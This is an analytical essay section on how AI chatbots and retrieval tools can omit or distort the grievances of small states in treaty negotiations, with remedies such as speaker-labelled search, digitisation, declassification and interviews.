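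The dispute became very public at the UN biodiversity conference in Montreal in December 2022. Many developing countries wanted a new biodiversity fund separate from the Facility, but the final deal asked the Facility to set one up. In the closing session, the delegate of the Democratic Republic of the Congo said the country could not support the deal. The conference president, China's environment minister, declared it adopted within minutes, and delegates from Cameroon and Uganda protested. A UN lawyer then advised that the Congolese delegate had not made a formal objection, though many newspapers reported the objection.

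The main complaints have been public for about twenty years. The chatbot omitted them because its collection covered one negotiating session on another treaty and contained few documents about the Facility's history. Some other grievances may still be undocumented, such as a small ministry's complaint about an agency that manages its grants and may manage the next one.

### Climate finance in two vocabularies

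In 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries. The OECD reported in 2015 that they had mobilised about $62 billion in 2014. India's finance ministry replied that the only credible figure was $2.2 billion.

They were counting different things. The OECD included loans at their full value and private investment that public money had helped to attract. The Indian ministry counted only what special climate funds had actually paid out. How to count loans makes a large difference. Suppose a government borrows $100 million for ten years at 2% interest, and repays the whole sum at the end. If money is worth 5% a year, the repayments have a present value of:

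2 × (1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + … + 1/1.05¹⁰) + 100/1.05¹⁰ ≈ $77 million

The lender has given away about $23 million but can report $100 million of climate finance. The borrower can say that it received $23 million of help and took on a debt.

At the 2024 climate conference in Baku, governments replaced the old target with $300 billion a year by 2035.

| Subject | Institution's wording | India's wording |
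|---|---|---|
| Climate finance in 2014 | About $62 billion, according to the OECD | $2.2 billion |
| The Baku target | An agreement to "triple finance to developing countries", according to the UN climate secretariat | "An optical illusion" |

Both descriptions of the Baku target have some basis. The $300 billion target is three times the earlier $100 billion one, but with inflation of 3% a year, $300 billion in 2035 would buy only what about $217 billion bought in 2024. Rich countries had complaints too, including that China and the Gulf states had no obligation to contribute, so a chatbot that reported only India's criticism would also be one-sided.

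Plenty has been written about this dispute, so there is little reason for a model to leave it out. But India's large finance ministry has economists who can challenge an OECD report in detail. A Pacific island government that distrusts the figures for its own loans may have nobody to do the same, and its objections may differ from India's.

### Sentences without actors

Official language can obscure a grievance even when it mentions every event. Franco Moretti and Dominique Pestre showed how in *Bankspeak* (2015), a study of the World Bank's annual reports from 1946 to 2012. Early reports described particular loans, ports and power stations, while later ones relied more on long lists and on abstract nouns made from verbs, such as "implementation" and "management". The word "and" rose from less than 3% of all words to nearly 7%.

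A verb usually needs a subject, so turning it into a noun lets a writer leave out who acted. In an invented example, "The lender demanded lower spending, so the ministry dismissed 4,000 teachers" identifies who did what. "Implementation of the fiscal adjustment programme entailed a reduction in education personnel" could describe the same events, but it omits the lender's demand and the ministry's decision. A model asked to summarise the second sentence has no information about whom the teachers blamed, or whether the ministry blamed the lender.

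Moretti and Pestre did not compare the reports with borrowers' accounts, so their study can't show how many complaints disappeared in this way. The Bank's work had also moved from building things towards advising on policy, which would produce more abstract nouns even if nobody wanted to hide a conflict.

Language models can also misstate who wanted the policies attached to an International Monetary Fund loan. A government formally requests a loan in a letter of intent, signed by its finance minister and often its central bank governor, that lists the policies it promises to carry out. Fund staff usually negotiate the contents beforehand. A model that relies on the letter may write that the government "decided" to cut fuel subsidies, when the government had resisted the cut and signed because it needed the money. In other cases, a minister who wanted the cut tells voters that the Fund insisted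 on it. The letter alone does not show whether the government wanted the cut.

### Three kinds of harm

A chatbot might get the law wrong, for example by saying that a customary rule exists because 160 states were silent. This harm is the easiest to identify, because a lawyer can check the answer against the rules on evidence. It could also be the most serious, because a court or government might act on the answer. Deeks and Hollis point out that national courts may find these tools attractive for questions of international law. They worry about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's answer over other evidence. If enough lawyers accept the same mistaken answer, they could change what other lawyers expect the law to be.

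The chatbot's remark about the Global Environment Facility was true but one-sided. It would not harm a user who only wanted to know where to apply for money, but it becomes harmful when the user has to judge whether the fund works well or decide whether to support a rival.

**A false belief that no dispute exists.** This depends on the reader as well as the answer. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that states disagree about a fund. If a chatbot mentions 60% of real disputes and invents one 5% of the time, an answer that mentions none should lower the user's estimate to:

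(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 30%

If the chatbot mentions only 20% of real disputes, an answer that mentions none is weak evidence and should lower the estimated probability of a dispute only to about 46%. Users rarely know these rates, and many probably treat a confident answer that mentions no dispute as proof that there isn't one, so they have no reason to ask the follow-up question that might have brought out the objections.

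These harms can occur separately. A one-sided answer need not mislead a specialist, and a beginner can draw a false conclusion even from an accurate answer. A wrong statement of law can even favour the weaker side, as the high seas chatbot's answer on common heritage did.

### Small delegations and the evidence of harm

Ziegler and colleagues are the main source on how delegations use chatbots, and their evidence is what some of the team saw at the UN. They don't report how many delegates used ChatGPT, which countries those delegates came from or whether they checked its answers. The observations date from 2023, and many more officials probably use such tools now.

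Small delegations have the most to gain from chatbots. Ziegler and colleagues describe officials who change posts often, join negotiations on subjects new to them and have little time to prepare. A chatbot can explain a treaty quickly, help with formal English and partly make up for lost institutional memory by finding decisions from years before. Large delegations can use the same tools, but they also have specialists to correct the chatbot's mistakes.

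A new official from a small state may not learn why a predecessor objected to similar wording ten years earlier, or that another small state has the same complaint and could be an ally. This is a greater risk than a delegate forgetting a grievance that the government cares about now, which is unlikely. Officials in donor countries whose chatbots describe a fund as popular may be surprised when recipients oppose it, and may mistake a long-standing complaint for a new demand.

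No one appears to have documented a case in which a chatbot's omission led a state to accept a worse deal, lose a legal argument or overlook a potential ally. To show such harm, a researcher would need the chatbot's answer and evidence that an official relied on it and would otherwise have acted differently. Governments seldom publish such evidence, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist. Ziegler and colleagues cite research in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their views without noticing. Delegates could plausibly be influenced in the same way, but they usually have instructions from their capital and colleagues who read their drafts.

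Ziegler and colleagues also warn that chatbots could do harm even if all their answers were good. Under the high seas treaty, richer countries are supposed to help poorer ones build their own legal and scientific expertise. A donor that wanted to save money could argue that a chatbot now provides that expertise. The recipient would then have fewer trained people to notice a bad clause, write an objection and get it on the record.

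## How missing grievances can be restored, and where that fails

Each of the four kinds of absence needs its own remedy, and different people would have to provide each one.

| Where the grievance disappeared | Possible remedy | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| In the collection but not in the answer | More specific questions, or a different kind of search | Users and developers |
| Public but not in the collection | Digitisation, translation and a wider choice of sources | Libraries and developers |
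| Written but not public | Declassification | Governments and the UN |
| Never written | Interviews | Researchers, and delegates willing to talk |

### Finding objections already in the collection

Users can ask which states objected to a rule, what each one said and at which meeting. The high seas chatbot listed three criticisms of environmental assessment when its makers asked for them. But a user has to suspect a dispute before asking about it, so it would be safer for the tool to look for objections every time. *WARP* (2026), which studies how to search for a population's opinions, adds three searches on each subject, for positive experiences, the biggest complaints and neutral facts. Its prompts are about online sellers, but a treaty tool could use similar ones about delegations.

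Ordinary searches need this help. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* that developers build search systems as if every question had one correct answer. They cite a benchmark, *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (2024), on which searches found every perspective in only 40% of cases. Its questions had only two or three perspectives on average, while a treaty negotiation may have dozens. Removing near-duplicate passages can make the problem worse, because a program might discard either "the treaty shares benefits fairly" or "the treaty does not share benefits fairly" as a repeat of the other, since they use almost the same words.

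Agrawal and colleagues, who work at Amazon, had a model label each document before the search began. The labels covered the subject, the opinion, its strength and the kind of person who wrote it. To test the method on sellers' forums and hotel reviews, they measured how far the opinions in the search results differed from those in the whole collection. In a simplified version, a favourable passage counts as +1 and a critical one as −1, and the measure is:

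distance = 2 × |critical share of the collection − critical share of the results|

If 20% of a collection is critical and all ten retrieved passages are favourable, the distance between the collection's mix of views and the retrieved mix is 0.4. Reserving two of the ten places for critical passages reduces it to zero. In the real tests, labelling reduced the distance by 18% to 48%.

On the forums, however, the labelled search drew on a narrower range of people. Its results covered 68% of business-size categories, compared with 78% for the ordinary search. A treaty tool could fail in the same way if it found many complaints but all of them came from India and Brazil. Even a distance of zero would only mean that the results match the written record, so it can't correct for complaints that never entered the collection.

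### Searching by speaker

Searching by speaker requires text that is labelled with who said it. *The UN Security Council debates 1992-2023* (2019) describes a collection that splits meeting records into single speeches and labels each with a country. *Stakeholder Suite* (2025), a system for mapping public debates, uses a model to rewrite each paragraph so that it names the speaker and replaces words such as "we" and "this project" with what they refer to. Without this step, a passage that says only "we cannot accept this" doesn't show who is objecting or to what. A diplomatic tool should also keep the original wording, since a small change can soften an objection.

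Tritella, Pozzi and Palmonari (2026), in *Who Speaks Matters*, built a tool of this kind, ParliamentRAG, for Italy's Chamber of Deputies. They divided 40,416 speeches into about 151,000 passages and linked each one to its speaker and party group. The tool ranks passages by a weighted score:

score = 0.35 × relevance + 0.25 × salience + 0.20 × coverage + 0.15 × diversity + 0.05 × authority

The salience score is higher for political content than for procedural phrases. The coverage and diversity scores favour a spread of groups and speakers, and the authority score estimates a speaker's expertise on the subject. With invented figures, an official passage might score 0.9 for relevance, 0.5 for salience, 0.8 for authority, and 0 for both coverage and diversity, a total of 0.48. A protest from a group not yet in the results might score 0.5 for relevance, 0.9 for salience, 0.2 for authority, and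 1 for both coverage and diversity. Its total would be 0.76, so it would rank higher despite being less relevant.

The model then writes one section for each party group, with a note if it has no evidence for a group. It can't invent quotations, because it only marks where each one belongs and a program copies the words from the transcript.

In a test on 15 topics, ParliamentRAG quoted 97% of the groups and Google's NotebookLM quoted 95%. All of ParliamentRAG's quotations were exact, as were 95% of NotebookLM's. Six experts rated both tools, and none of the differences in their ratings was statistically significant. But NotebookLM received relevant passages that ParliamentRAG's search had found, mixed with irrelevant ones, so the test provides little evidence of how much searching by speaker helps. It does suggest that an ordinary tool can quote nearly every group if it has the right passages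 and clear instructions.

The method would need changes for the UN. The Italian chamber has ten groups, but an answer can't have a section for each of 193 member states, and a section for each bloc would hide disagreements within it. The authority score is also higher for people who speak often and sponsor bills, which would favour large delegations. Tritella and colleagues gave the score a low weight partly to protect small groups. Thirteen of the 400 elected deputies never spoke in a full session, so the collection has no speeches by them to retrieve.

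### Adding documents to the collection

Some tools leave out objections because of what their developers chose to include. *ChatBBNJ* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for people who had missed the high seas negotiations and needed to learn the treaty quickly. Its developers trained it on questions and answers that a model had written from the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, the high seas treaty and its draft. To answer a question, the assistant searches the treaty and the draft. Neither text contains delegations' statements, so searching them can't turn up a protest. The developers also removed training questions that another model couldn't answer from the text, so the training included no examples of replying that a document doesn't contain the answer.

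Explanations of position, submitted proposals and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's reports would fill much of this gap. So would papers from the South Centre and the Third World Network, a research and campaign group based in Malaysia. Both organisations argue for developing countries, and may make a bloc sound more united than it is. They are not fully independent of each other, since Martin Khor directed the Third World Network before heading the South Centre from 2009. The Bulletin is more neutral, but it depends on government funding. A tool should therefore identify the source of each complaint, and show whether a government made it or an outside group described it.

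Digitised statements can reveal disagreements that are less obvious in votes. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (2017) introduced the UN General Debate Corpus, a collection of governments' speeches in the General Assembly's general debate. *Disunited Nations?* (2018) uses the speeches from 1970 to 2014 to find such disagreements. The speeches include specific accusations against named states as well as broad complaints. In one example from 1974, Greece accused Turkish troops of "bombing hospitals and schools".

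The other collection is *TradeVerse*, which organises 1,170 complaints that members of the World Trade Organization raised about one another's trade rules between 1995 and 2026. It identifies who complained, who supported the complaint and who responded. The European Union was the most frequent respondent, with 224 complaints, followed by India with 118. A model could search this material for what a particular country said about a stronger partner. It would still have to select carefully, because members discussed one complaint at 52 meetings, and the longest exchange runs to more than 100,000 words.

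Machine translation makes it cheap to add speeches in other languages. Developers should keep the original beside the translation so readers can check whether a cautious phrase became milder or harsher in English.

### Opening confidential files

Declassification can restore complaints that governments wrote down and kept secret, but it takes a long time. Kofi Annan left 1,200 boxes of records after ten years as UN Secretary-General (Price, 2019, *Kofi Annan Declassified*). The UN's library announced access to digitised material from them in 2019, 12 years after he left office. A small state's mission may have far fewer files than the Secretary-General's office, and nobody to sort them.

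If the United States meets its 30-year target for publishing diplomatic papers, its record of the last high seas session in 2023 will appear around 2053. By then, the parties will have settled how to share the proceeds of genetic resources. A government can release its own papers sooner, but a note of a private meeting also exposes the other side, which may have spoken only because it expected secrecy. The government that complained may also lose a partner's trust or, like the Maldives after the Copenhagen leak, be accused of selling its support.

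It would be safer for a government or bloc to write down its grievances soon after a negotiation and set a date for their release. Before that date, it could check whether anyone named in the document is still at risk. Language models make a mistaken release harder to correct, because a developer can delete a file from a search collection but can't easily remove what a model has learned from it.

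### Interviewing the people who were there

If nobody wrote a grievance down, someone has to ask the people who had it. The UN Intellectual History Project did this for the UN's economic and social ideas. It interviewed 79 people, partly to find ideas that had only been discussed in private, according to its page *Oral Histories*. Its directors wrote that many people who had worked for international cooperation had "largely undocumented careers and experiences" (Weiss, Carayannis and colleagues, *UN Voices*, 2005). The *List of Interviewees* includes prominent thinkers from developing countries, such as the economists Adebayo Adedeji of Nigeria and Samir Amin of Egypt, and links to transcripts that a model could search.

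In 2012, the UN's library put online more than 200 interviews with people including former delegates, UN staff and journalists, as UN News reported in *With launch of oral history collection, UN sheds light into its past*. The interviews had taken 25 years, and researchers at Yale University conducted some of them. According to *Yale Oral History Project*, many interviewees would never write down their experiences.

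These projects recovered memories that no document contained, but they were not designed to find the grievances of weaker states. A junior delegate who left a fisheries meeting angry is unlikely to appear in any of the collections. The United Nations describes the people in its collection as "eminent persons" who witnessed or took part in major events. The Intellectual History Project began by selecting people its directors had encountered, according to *A Methodological Note*. Yale's interviewees all believed that the UN was "an extraordinary organization", and each could correct the transcript before it was final.

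Interviews about a treaty would work better if they were held within months of it and included delegates from states that lost an argument. Forty interviews of 90 minutes each would produce roughly half a million words, which could be a large share of the available text on an obscure negotiation. Some delegates would need their government's permission to speak. Interviewers should also interview the other side.

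### A legal tool that admits gaps

In July 2026 Nanda and colleagues proposed a legal tool that would alert users when the law is unsettled or a search may be incomplete. It would use their database of 377 provisions from the high seas treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity and the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 agreement on genetic resources. Experts had recorded each provision as a relation between two parties, following the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. They recorded Article 14(3) of the high seas treaty, for example, as a duty of the treaty's parties to place genetic resources and data in public repositories, and a matching right of others to have them do so.

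On the 15 legal questions, the best of the four models had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.53. The two measures are:

precision = relevant provisions returned ÷ all provisions returned

recall = relevant provisions returned ÷ all relevant provisions

For every 100 relevant provisions, a model with these scores would return about 53 and miss about 47. It would also return about 16 irrelevant ones. In the experiment, most of the omissions were benefit-sharing duties that apply only when several conditions overlap, such as the use of both traditional knowledge and genetic data. The model was therefore weakest on a subject especially important to developing countries. *A Hohfeldian Knowledge Base for LLM-Assisted Legal Information Retrieval* (2025), which first reported the experiment, describes raising recall without lowering precision as an open problem.

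Nanda and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an imagined research group that collects marine samples inside and outside a coastal state's waters, using an Indigenous community's knowledge. The group publishes the genetic data, and a company uses the data to develop a product. The tool could give three kinds of output.

| Output | Example | What happens to an unrecorded grievance |
|---|---|---|
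| A settled answer | Parties must give notice before anyone collects samples on the high seas | The rule looks uncontroversial, even if a state resents it |
| Competing obligations | The Nagoya Protocol protects the community's share, but does not cover the high seas, and the high seas treaty leaves the link between the two unresolved | The user sees that the texts conflict, but not which states wanted what |
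| A notice of incompleteness | The search may have missed relevant provisions | The same notice appears whether or not a grievance exists |

The second output would improve on the high seas chatbot's answer about common heritage, because users would learn that the law is unsettled. But none of the three would reveal a grievance that no document contains. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a system "cannot compute its own recall" without experts' answers to compare with. They suggest a standing reminder that searches are partial and a future check that follows cross-references between articles and reports any articles the search missed. That check would still miss demands that never became articles. For example, the high seas treaty has no provision on intellectual property, so no cross-reference leads to one.

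They also distinguish gaps in a model's knowledge from unsettled law, which more data can't resolve. An unrecorded grievance is a gap in knowledge, since a delegate could supply the missing information.

A treaty tool could compare a conference's programme with its published records and mark the meetings with no record. This would show where objections might have gone unrecorded, but not whether anyone raised any. It would miss the smallest gatherings, which never appear on a programme.

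### How to say that the record is thin

Consider the question that Ziegler and colleagues put to their chatbot, whether the high seas treaty prioritised benefit-sharing from the perspective of developing countries. A better answer might read:

The treaty requires benefit-sharing, and developed parties must pay into a special fund until the parties decide how to share commercial proceeds. The Group of 77 and China called the text a victory for developing countries, but also mentioned "immense pressures" during the talks without saying who applied them. Nicaragua complained that the process made it hard for smaller developing countries to take part. Delegates held most of the talks on genetic resources in private, so public documents do not fully show which demands each country gave up or why, and a country's silence in them does not mean it was satisfied.

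This answer attributes each view to whoever expressed it and gives a specific reason for the gap. It includes no guesses that small states felt bullied or gave up intellectual property rules in exchange for the fund.

The warning is useful because it is specific to these talks. Users would soon ignore a warning that appeared on every answer. The tool could also suggest asking the delegations, which at the UN are often in the same building.

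### Invented complaints

A model that speaks on behalf of a state can write a plausible complaint that the state never made. In one *TradeVerse* test, six models read the history of a trade dispute and wrote the final statement of the country under criticism. Their statements were fluent and diplomatic but shared little specific content with the real ones. Two diplomats with the same instructions would also choose different words, so the low overlap doesn't prove that the models invented anything. In another test, the models had to identify the responding country after the researchers hid every country's name. All six did worse on non-Western respondents. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, identified 92% of Western respondents and 75% of the others. The models may have learned less about non-Western countries' disputes, which would also make them worse at speaking for those countries.

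Studies of simulated people suggest how the errors arise. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. The models tended to misrepresent groups and make their members seem too alike. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) explains that a model told to adopt an identity repeats what outsiders say about the group more often than what its members say about themselves. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) also found that models portray marginalised groups more uniformly. States are not demographic groups, but outsiders write much of the English text about small states, so a model speaking for Tuvalu might complain about rising seas when the delegate's complaint is about fishing licences.

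Simulated voices can still help people think of questions. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested a tool that listened to a discussion and invented three people who were absent but might be affected by the decisions. Nineteen students used it while preparing questions on their university's environmental policy. An imaginary small business owner prompted groups to ask experts about costs, and most students thought the tool raised useful points. Some found the tool's questions too general, and one warned that it could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". That student suggested listing the missing points without inventing people to express them.

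A treaty researcher could use a model in this way to prepare questions for Tuvalu's delegates, as long as nobody recorded the model's suggestions as Tuvalu's views. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly argues that a government can't meet a duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say.

### False balance

Giving dissent more space can also mislead. One of the scoring instructions in *WARP* rates an answer as fairer if it includes every viewpoint, even if that gives rare opinions disproportionate space. Suppose 60 states spoke about a treaty and three objected. An answer with one paragraph for supporters and one for critics would suggest an even split. But in a 300-word answer, strictly proportional space would give the critics 15 words, too few to explain a technical objection.

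The answer can avoid both problems by giving the numbers and then using as much space as the reasons require. A reader who sees "Three of the 60 states that spoke objected" knows how common the objection was, however long the explanation that follows. Numbers should not decide everything, though. If the three objectors are the only states whose waters the treaty affects, a good answer should include that fact.

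### Helping small delegations keep records

Most of these remedies come after a negotiation, but models could also help delegates put more on record during it. Ziegler and colleagues describe officials who spend many hours on ceremonial phrases and summaries of earlier texts. They suggest tools that explain what a change between two drafts means, and tools that summarise what citizens say in public consultations. A delegate who understands a change the same evening has time to object to it. If a model cut the work on a written objection from six hours to two, a delegation with 12 hours to spare could submit six objections instead of two.

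The model could also help with private records. After an informal meeting, a delegate could dictate who had blocked a proposal and what they had offered, and the model could turn this into a dated note for the ministry. The next official would then know why the country had objected, without the details being made public. The ministry would need a system that keeps its files private, particularly if a donor named in the notes is paying for the software.

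Machine-drafted statements may become more alike, however. No one seems to have measured this at the UN, but the generic statements in *TradeVerse* are some reason for concern. If several islands ask the same chatbot for a statement on the same treaty, they may get similar paragraphs, and a complaint that only one of them has could disappear. Later models would then learn from those statements. In the same study, five of the six models wrote statements closer to the real ones when given the whole history of the dispute, which suggests a partial remedy. Delegates could give a model their country's earlier statements, write the complaint in their own words first, and use the model only to correct the language. Researchers could check whether delegations' statements have become more similar since chatbots became common.

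Ziegler and colleagues give no example of a donor that has cut assistance because chatbots exist, but they also fear that officials will use a chatbot instead of seeking that assistance. Either change would undermine several of these remedies, which depend on skilled people. A model can draft an objection in minutes, but a small state still needs a lawyer who can tell whether the draft is right and a delegate who is free to deliver it at the meeting.
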